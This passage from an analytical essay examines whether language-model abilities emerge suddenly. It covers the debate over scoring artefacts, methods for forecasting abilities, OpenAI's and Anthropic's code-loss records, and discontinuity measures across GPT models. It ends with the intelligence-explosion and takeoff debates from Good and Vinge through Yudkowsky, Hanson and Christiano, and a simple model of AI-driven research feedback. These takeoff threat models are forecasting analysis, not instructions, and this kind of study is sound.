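|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining from written-out working in 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
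| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding popular falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
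| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is a good example of an unforeseen ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test when given one example. Its developers suspected its left-to-right design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test with the same left-to-right design and about eight times the compute, so GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a flaw in the design.

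Wei and colleagues stress that the thresholds in the table are not fixed. A PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tests where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model did little better than guess, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. At first, fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at 68 billion. Another team soon got it to work at 11 billion with a different architecture.

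The graphs also have few points. GPT-3's two largest versions are about 13-fold apart in both parameters and compute, with no version in between. If a score is near zero for the smaller version and respectable for the larger, the graph doesn't show whether the score rose suddenly or gradually between them.

### How scoring can make a jump

A test that accepts only the exact answer gives a model no credit for getting four digits out of five right. Wei and colleagues recognized that this might make steady improvement look like a jump. On the six tests they checked, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat.

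In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a full explanation on this. Suppose that loss falls smoothly with size. The probability *p* of getting one token right, which is e raised to the power of minus the loss, then rises smoothly too. But if an answer has *n* tokens and the grader wants every one of them right, the chance of passing is about *p*ⁿ. (This treats errors as independent, which the paper admits is not true.)

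The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps. For a task of ten steps it gives:

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The largest gain in accuracy per step, from 0.50 to 0.80, raises the success rate in the last column only to one in nine. The smaller gain from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it to nine in ten. On a test of 100 problems, the model at 0.50 would most likely score zero, the same as a model with no ability at the task. With a hundred steps, the rise comes at even higher accuracy. The success rate is 0.6% at an accuracy of 0.95 per step, 37% at 0.99, and 90% at 0.999.

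Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they graded each answer as simply right or wrong, accuracy jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved steadily. They also generated many more test problems and found that even the small models did slightly better than chance.

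Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests whose emergent abilities Wei had listed by hand. Over 92% of those abilities appeared under just two of the 39 scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. They then rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps in its performance disappeared. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition networks, for instance by giving credit only when a network classified a whole row of characters correctly.

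The arithmetic experiment is the most convincing part, because only the grading changed. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because if most tests in the collection use those two scoring methods, most of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The paper also points out that with about 220 tests, 40 scoring methods and ten families of models, a few apparent jumps would occur by chance.

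Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" in bigger models. The institute's article suggested that people could stop worrying about unpredictable large models. The paper more carefully claims only that some of the reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, and it explicitly leaves open whether language models can have such abilities.

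### What smooth scoring leaves over

An obvious objection is that success on the whole task is what matters in use. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Someone worried about a model writing malicious software would find little reassurance in hearing that last year's model got 90% of the steps right. In the ten-step example, the customer sees a sudden change from a useless model to a reliable one, even if the number of wrong steps falls gradually.

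In principle, anyone who tracked accuracy per step could have predicted the change. This works for addition, where the steps are digits. It is much harder for real work such as finding a security hole or proving a new theorem, because nobody can list the steps, let alone grade a weak model on each of them.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. The curves for different sizes coincided, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

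On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four are an English collection of exam questions, a Chinese one, a set of school-level word problems called GSM8K, and its Chinese translation.

Du and colleagues repeated the exam tests using a smooth measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and still found the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but it can improve without the model getting better at the questions. A model that learns to give four options equal probability gets a better Brier score than one that guesses confidently, even if it doesn't know any of the answers. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found a threshold under a smooth measure, on the same English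 exam questions and on a test of common sense.

So the scoring explanation accounts for much of the early evidence, but not all of it. The rest looks more like a change in the rate of improvement than a sudden jump from guessing to mastery. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the models improved gradually once their loss fell below 2.2.

A bend still matters for prediction. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to chance on those four tests. A laboratory with only those models would have seen no sign in the scores that the ability would appear.

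It is an open question why a bend occurs. Du and colleagues think it is related to difficulty, since the four tests with a threshold were harder than the other eight. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that fits this, in which a model learns language as many small, separate skills. The model learns these skills one by one, but it can't do a task that needs several of them until it has learned the last one. Some abilities would then be new in kind at the level of the task, even though nothing dramatic happens inside the model when they appear.

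Du and colleagues also found that a larger model had no advantage over a smaller one with the same loss, so the third premise should refer to loss rather than size. This finding holds for base models trained on the same text, but not across companies or after reinforcement learning, since GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal losses and very different scores. The figure of 2.2 also does not apply to OpenAI's models, because their losses are for different text.

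### Predicting an ability before any model has it

People worry most that nobody will foresee a sudden new ability. Snell and colleagues tested whether it is possible to predict, using only models that score at chance, when a better model will score above chance.

Snell and colleagues' method relies on fine-tuning. A model that does no better than chance on word problems may begin to solve some after training on a few hundred or a few thousand solved ones. With more examples, even weaker models can do so. They measured the loss at which scores start to rise for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extrapolated it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one, and in some cases the prediction worked for models with up to four times the compute of those in the fit.

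That range is short compared with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 67 times as much compute. An error of 0.1 in loss is also larger than the improvement from ten times the compute, which would lower the loss of a GPT-3-sized run by only about 0.06 under the refitted Chinchilla formula.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned how models' scores develop from the records of publicly available models. It predicted accuracy on 66 tests with an average error of about 2%, compared with 3.6% for the usual curve. Scores on some of those tests improve steadily with scale, while others level off and a few get worse. But the network bases its predictions partly on a model's earlier scores, which provide little information when they are all at chance.

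*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best result so far. The researchers got information out of models that score almost zero by helping them. If a model can't solve a word problem, they show it the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words blanked out, or mix in a stronger model's predictions as it writes. Accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases from none to nearly everything, even in very weak models.

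Help and compute turn out to be roughly interchangeable. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit accuracy with an S-shaped curve whose input is

β₁ × log(compute) + β₂ × help + β₃

so a certain amount of help is worth a certain multiple of compute. After fitting the curve to small models with all levels of help, they set the help to zero and the compute to that of a much larger model, and read off the forecast.

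The researchers tried this on Delphi, an open series of base models built with twelve different amounts of compute. Without help, the models get almost none of the GSM8K word problems right until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7%. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the researchers forecast the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. The model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and harder tests, including contest mathematics, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

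This is strong evidence against the idea that emergent abilities are unpredictable by nature, but it has limits. The method needs worked solutions, so someone must already be able to do the task and have thought of testing for it. All the "future" models already existed. The study's main results also exclude cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so they are weaker evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple curves in controlled experiments but frequently departs from them when models come from different training pipelines, as commercial models do.

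### Abilities and loss levels at OpenAI

The most direct evidence on loss and ability in commercial models is Pachocki's November 2026 post, which pairs the two. The levels below come from two news summaries of the post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 杨's Chinese report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026). The last column is calculated from the loss.

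| Loss | Base model | Ability | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| below 0.80 | not named | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics | over 45% |
| about 0.76 | not named | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
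| 0.68 to 0.70 | expected | further transformative abilities, unspecified | 50% to 51% |

The ten-step example helps explain how the step from 40% to 47% could separate a chatbot that reasons passably from a machine that settles open problems. Small gains per token multiply over a long piece of work, such as a proof or a program. Between the second row and the fourth, loss fell by 0.15 per token. Over 100 tokens that adds up to 15, so the later model gives a typical passage of the test code that long a probability about three million times higher (e¹⁵).

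However, this pairing is weak evidence that abilities switch on at particular losses. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after the fact, with about one model for each level, and any ability can be matched to some loss that way. Step-by-step reasoning also predates GPT-4. Wei and colleagues found that it helped LaMDA, which used less than a hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute, so 0.91 is at best the loss at which OpenAI found it useful. The measurements are also in some doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also reports that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

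Reinforcement learning is the larger complication. Writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news's report on the post, yet OpenAI's mathematical models depend on it. Ivanov likewise found that open-weight models keep improving at a fixed loss. According to 杨, Pachocki answers that prompting and later training only draw out abilities already hidden in the base model. If Pachocki is right, a model's loss indicates what it could do with the best later training. Users may not see an ability until someone finds that training, months or years later, so the ability could appear suddenly with no change in loss.

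Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss is slightly unfair to outsiders, since OpenAI had never published the scale, but it is fair to the field as a whole. Gwern argued in 2020 that understanding would come as loss fell, and he was broadly right, but he didn't say which abilities would come at which loss. Pachocki's own forecast doesn't say this either, and according to 杨, he says that people don't yet have tests that could measure the abilities he expects next. Without such tests, neither the fine-tuning method nor the hinting method has anything to extrapolate.

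Nobody knows how far 0.68 is from the floor for this code. 杨 lists this among Pachocki's caveats, with the warning that a tiny improvement close to the floor could bring a large gain in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but almost two thirds if it is 0.65.

### Whether a surprise could be a leap

On this evidence, the third premise is true in a weaker form than the argument for fear requires. Laboratories have repeatedly built models with abilities that nobody had forecast, and this will probably continue as long as laboratories lack tests for the next ones. Success on whole tasks does rise sharply, and that is what matters to a user or a victim. The case for abilities that are new in kind is the weakest, because many small models that seemed to lack an ability had a little of it, and others acquired it with better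 training.

None of these surprises came close to a sudden improvement in every ability. The highest compute threshold in Wei and colleagues' table is 28,000 times the lowest. Models crossed one or a few thresholds at a time, gaining abilities such as adding longer numbers or recognising a word's meaning. The results at 0.76 were far more impressive, and in mathematics they went beyond what people had managed, but the model did not become superhuman at everything else. For one training run to produce a superintelligence, a great many thresholds would have to lie close together.

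There is reason to think some abilities do appear suddenly. If most long tasks fail because the model slips at some step, then a general gain in reliability would bring many of them within reach together. Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 0.5% raises success on a hundred-step task from 0.6% to 61%, whether the task is in accounting or chemistry. This seems to me the strongest version of the premise, and it doesn't require a mysterious change inside the model.

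A tenfold cut in errors is a lot to expect from one training run, though. If errors per step shrank only as fast as avoidable loss does under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the cut would take about 400,000 times the compute. That is about six years of progress at the pace of recent years, counting both better algorithms and larger runs, and it would be spread over many models. The pace may have increased, as Cotra and Denain found OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Reinforcement learning can also cut errors in a single field much faster than the average loss falls, especially in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Another field could therefore change as abruptly as mathematics did, but a simultaneous jump in nearly all fields would require errors to fall much more than the scaling laws predict from size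 alone.

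## Whether the GPT record contains a sudden jump

A jump in nearly every field from one training run would be unprecedented, but smaller jumps could have occurred in the eight years of GPT models so far. Checking for them requires a definition of "sudden" that doesn't depend on how surprised people were.

### Counting a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts used a simple measure in its studies of the history of technology. It extended the earlier trend to the date of an advance, took the amount by which the advance beat the trend, and divided by the earlier yearly pace:

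years ahead = (new value − value expected from the trend) ÷ earlier progress per year

By this measure the first atomic bombs were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend, because the energy in a kilogram of explosive had risen so slowly before them. AI Impacts looked for jumps of at least ten years and found ten clear cases of more than a century. It found no ten-year jump in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, where the most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years of progress.

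A discontinuity is different from a lasting change of pace. If a score has been rising by 6 points a year and one new model beats the trend by 60 points, that is a discontinuity of ten years, even if progress then goes back to 6 points a year. If progress instead speeds up to 14 points a year and stays there, the score will be 60 points above the old trend after seven and a half years, but no single model will have come as a shock, and anyone watching the score will have had years of warning.

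The measure needs an earlier trend, so it doesn't work for the first model of its kind. It also divides the size of an advance by the earlier pace of progress, so if progress had almost stopped, even a modest advance looks like many years' worth. This matters for OpenAI's loss figures.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

Most long data series start with GPT-2, so they contain no earlier trend to compare it with. GPT-3 was certainly a jump in training compute, which rose 160-fold in the 15 months after GPT-2. At the usual growth rate for notable models, about 4.3-fold a year, that increase would have taken three and a half years. But GPT-3's loss was no better than its size predicted. Loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, while the 2020 scaling law for model size predicted 1.60.

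GPT-4 is easier to test, because by then researchers had common benchmarks. On the exam questions in 57 subjects, the best scores went from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.6% in March 2022, or about 13 points a year. A straight line gives 80.5% for March 2023. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which puts it about half a year ahead. (A line through two points is a crude trend, and a percentage can't keep rising by 13 points a year.)

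The ECI, which combines many benchmarks, shows a larger step. In Epoch AI's table, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 113. The best models that don't reason at length have improved by about 6 points a year, so the 13-point gap equals about 2.2 years of progress. No other model in the table matched GPT-4 for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it by a fraction of a point. But OpenAI's own June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores only 122, and the margins of error on these early models are about five points either way. The rate of 6 points a year is also based on GPT-4 and later models, since the table has few older ones. GPT-4 was probably a year or two ahead of the trend, but the data are too imprecise to narrow that estimate much.

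METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has a measure that covers the whole period. It rates a model by the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates this length at about two seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for GPT-5, a 5,400-fold increase in six and a half years. METR originally estimated that the length doubled every seven months. At that pace, it would have grown from two seconds to an hour and a quarter by GPT-5's release. GPT-5 was therefore about nine months ahead of that pace, after a period in which parameters, training text and training methods all changed enormously.

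### The faster climb since 2024

Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI examined this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), using the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and used each curve to predict the following months. They then added the next data point and repeated the process. One of the eight was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date and so describes a literal singularity.

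Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best across the first three measures. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, so the record contains both a jump and a change of pace. Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the result doesn't rule out a gradual acceleration.

The jump was small. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores 136.6 on the ECI, four points above the best non-reasoning model of that month, or about eight months of progress at the old pace. The full o1 followed in December and scored 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning model at the time, or about 15 months of progress.

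The change of pace has mattered more. From o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra, which scores 166, the best score rose by about 29 points in two years. At the old pace of 6 points a year, that rise would have taken almost five years. After o1, no model beat the previous record by more than about 3.5 points, which is three months of progress at the new pace. The lead of almost three years over the old trend built up over about a dozen releases.

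METR's measure shows a similar acceleration. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that models can handle has doubled about every three and a half months since 2024. That is tenfold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold. METR had suspected this acceleration earlier, but it had only six data points then.

The faster pace may be limited to certain kinds of work. The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so any acceleration would be hard to detect.

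The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI record by company. The pace of progress about doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and progress was roughly linear before and after. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups and reached Anthropic later. The data for single companies are sparse, but the pattern looks more like a new method spreading from one laboratory to another than like progress that keeps compounding.

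### OpenAI's loss record

The best case for a sudden jump comes from loss. OpenAI tested base models on its private codebase long before it published the results. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes that quotes the model's developers, includes the remark that this codebase was still their best held-out text, and a joke that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). According to overfeed.news, the 0.99 for GPT-3.5 is its score on the current test set, so the record doesn't combine results from different tests.

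The figure dropped from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, stayed nearly flat through the years of the pretraining pause, and began falling again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight segments to these figures, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model that does even better. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

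At the old pace of 0.022 a year, the loss would have taken almost seven years to fall by 0.15, from GPT-4's level to the 0.76 of OpenAI's mathematical model, whereas at the new pace it takes less than one. The fitted line falls by 0.12 over the nine months from February to November 2026. That much progress would have taken 5.3 years at the old pace, so by November OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend.

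No other series from the GPT record gives a number that large, but it is less than half of AI Impacts' ten years, and the progress was spread over several models. The number also depends heavily on the baseline, because the average of 0.022 a year combines a quick early drop with a long stretch of almost no change. GPT-4 came out about a year after the earliest GPT-3.5 models, so loss was then falling by at least 0.08 a year. Measured against that pace, the nine months of 2026 put OpenAI about nine months ahead.

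GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was already about level with GPT-5.5. A line through only OpenAI's best base model at each date, rather than through all its base models, would therefore start to fall a year earlier and bend less sharply.

### Whether more compute is enough

A rough calculation shows whether the fall needs any special explanation. In the scaling law of 2020, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes

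(0.91 ÷ 0.76)^(1/0.050) ≈ 37 times the compute

Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are 45 times apart. Starting from GPT-4's loss, the same law gives these predictions for later models:

| Model | Estimated compute, relative to GPT-4 | Predicted loss | OpenAI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0.91 (starting point) | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 10 | 0.81 | better than GPT-4, level with GPT-5.5 |
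| GPT-5 | about 3 | 0.86 | little different from GPT-4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | 0.75 | about 0.76, if this is the model |

The match in the last row is closer than one should expect from this method. OpenAI has described the 0.76 model by its results in mathematics, and it may be an unreleased relative of Astra with a different amount of compute. The compute estimates also include reinforcement learning, which does not reduce this loss. That may be why GPT-5 did worse than its row predicts.

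The exponent comes from small models trained and tested on web pages, whereas OpenAI's test text is code. The 2020 law also has no floor on the loss, and adding one greatly changes the compute estimate. If the loss above the floor shrinks as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes only about 13 times the compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, but well over 100 times if it is 0.65. The estimated factor of 45 would fit a floor of about 0.60, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that.

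The calculation also leaves out improvements in methods. Epoch AI's general estimate is that efficiency improves threefold a year. If that had held since GPT-4, Astra would have had the equivalent of about 2,100 times GPT-4's compute, and the 2020 scaling law would predict a loss of 0.62, which OpenAI came nowhere near.

Perhaps the usual efficiency gains do little to reduce this particular loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text helped as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better designs as much as 3.7 times. Together that is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. They judged the models by fairly easy quizzes, because a comparison by loss would be unfair to models trained on different text. Web pages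 chosen because they raise quiz scores won't necessarily help a model predict OpenAI's code. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text.

Compute has grown by about enough since GPT-4 to account for the whole fall. That doesn't show that compute caused it, but it makes the size of the fall look ordinary, even though the timing is odd.

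### Why the curve bent

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown in the fall of loss, as Cotra and Denain note. OpenAI's record does the opposite.

A delay in scaling up pretraining would explain this. In a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the project of about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud's date coincides with the bend in METR's chart. gw guesses that five or six months then passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. A very large training run usually takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more larger runs on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this happened, but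 calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

Faster research is the other substantive explanation. In a personal reply that Mowshowitz quotes, the METR employee known as Tenobrus thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development. Those gains could come from people, AI systems or both. Pachocki expects AI to help bring a burst of advances in pretraining, but perhaps starting in 2027. If he is right about the timing, that burst is not the main cause of what happened in 2026.

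The bend may also be partly an artefact, as Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, so a company that trains its models on more code will get a lower loss even if they improve at nothing else. Raschka mentions adjusting the share of code in the training text as a mundane change that still brings gains, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to increase that share. Ivanov's results on loss and ability in open-weight models are some evidence against this worry, because they came out about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. But those models come from other companies, and his results don't show what OpenAI put into its training text.

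Because the test set is small, its code may be unusually easy or hard. But every model was tested on the same code, so this would shift all the losses in roughly the same way. It would distort the trend only if newer models had trained on text that resembles the test set more closely.

A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could have distorted the figures for the earlier years. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that two equally capable models can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ in size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI doubled it for GPT-4o. With a larger vocabulary, each token tends to cover more text, which makes it harder to guess. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model no better than GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead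 of 0.91, and a model 5% better would appear to have made no progress.

Mowshowitz reports the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change of tokenizer. If it doesn't, the flat stretch hides some real progress, and the sevenfold figure overstates the change of pace. But a new tokenizer in 2024 can't have caused a fall that began in 2026.

Delay seems the best explanation of the bend. It requires no new kind of progress, it fits the dates, and the necessary compute exists. If it is right, the faster pace should end when the backlog of delayed work from 2024 and 2025 runs out. If loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, delay will no longer be a good explanation. OpenAI expects its next important abilities at a loss of 0.69. Starting from 0.76 in November 2026, its models would reach that level in about April 2027 at the new pace, but only in early 2030 at the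 old one.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing break

Anthropic published its own loss record on 4 December 2026, which allows a partial test of whether OpenAI's bend came mainly from making up for lost time. If it did, a company that hadn't stalled should show a smaller bend. METR found roughly this. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

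The two curves can be compared by shape but not by level. Their shapes favour delay as an explanation, though it may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had no long flat stretch to make up for and its loss also apparently began to fall a little faster. New data centres may have reached both companies at about the same time, or research may have become faster at both. The loss records alone aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

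A stronger objection to a sudden jump is that the models' capabilities show no matching break. The best ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, while OpenAI's base models hardly improved. It then rose by 15.0 points a year until Astra in September 2026, while loss fell steeply. METR's own capability index doesn't show a break either.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A larger gain from extra tokens can raise scores on benchmarks that let a model write at length, as both indices do, while loss stays almost the same. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two abilities. In 2024 and 2025 the improvements would have come mainly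 from longer and better reasoning, and in 2026 more of them would have come from better base models. METR presents this as a possibility and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

The idea fits Anthropic's experience. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on the ECI and other measures but left their loss almost unchanged. However, the idea doesn't explain why one source of progress would happen to weaken at about the rate that the other grew.

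The index may also be too imprecise to show a recent break. Its points come from a statistical model of benchmark results, and a gain from 160 to 166 need not be as large an improvement as one from 130 to 136. The newest scores are also less certain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 162 points, with a range from 159 to 165. That six-point range equals five months of progress at the recent pace, so the margin of error could still hide a burst that began in the spring of 2026.

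An average over many benchmarks could also hide a leap in one field, most obviously mathematics. AI Impacts' test is hard to apply there because GPT models had settled so few important open problems before 2026 that there was hardly a trend to extend. Dividing the advance by a pace close to zero would make it equal to centuries of earlier progress, mostly because the baseline was so low. If any part of the GPT record should be called a discontinuity, it is probably this advance in mathematics, which came in a year when the general index rose no faster than before.

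## Whether AI research by AI could turn growth into an explosion

The fifth premise requires models that speed up the research behind the next models, an idea that predates GPT-1 by half a century. A leap in models' mathematical ability does not start runaway growth by itself.

### Good and Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

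The argument has a gap because Good's definition doesn't specify whether each step takes less time than the last. The first machine might need ten years to design a better one, and that one might need twenty to design the next, because the easy improvements would be gone.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the outcome its popular name, the singularity, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA symposium. He meant a point beyond which our old ways of predicting the world stop working. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and people often confuse the two meanings. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computer networks, brain implants or biology instead of a single machine.

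### What each side means by fast

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about Good's missing step on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a jump that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades and put one project far ahead of everyone else. He argued that human researchers can't redesign their own brains, but an AI that rewrites its own code also improves its ability to rewrite it.

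Hanson objected mainly to the idea that the explosion would be local. He thought useful AI would consist of many parts, which companies would copy, trade and improve separately, so no single system would get far ahead. He still expected fast growth. Farming and then industry had each sped up economic growth more than fiftyfold, and he thought another such shift could make world output double in weeks or months instead of the roughly fifteen years it took at the time.

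In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long, so even this slow takeoff would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it. He expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse AI should come before any AI that can transform research, and companies would already be making money from the worse one.

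Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this again in 2021 and had trouble finding a near-term event on which they disagreed. They settled on whether an AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in the same week of July 2025. The result only slightly favors Yudkowsky, since he also thought it unlikely. Two rival companies succeeding at nearly the same time looks more like the world that Hanson and Christiano described.

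By then Yudkowsky had recast the dispute as a question about returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked whether a mind that invests its intelligence in making itself smarter gets back enough to invest more next time. A very simple mathematical model can make this question precise.

### A model of the loop

Let *I* be all the research done so far, starting at 1. Let *S* be the quality of the software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do when running it. Suppose that

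*S* = *I*^*r*

so that each doubling of all past research doubles software quality *r* times. Now suppose that AI does all the research. New research then arrives at the rate *S*:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*r*

For any *r* other than 1, the solution is

*I*^(1−*r*) = 1 + (1 − *r*)*t*

If *r* is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at *t* = 1/(*r* − 1), and *I* becomes infinite at that moment. If *r* is exactly 1, the solution is *I* = e^*t*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, *I* keeps growing without limit, but by a shrinking percentage each year.

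The doublings show the difference more plainly. Each one takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before:

| Doubling of *I* | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
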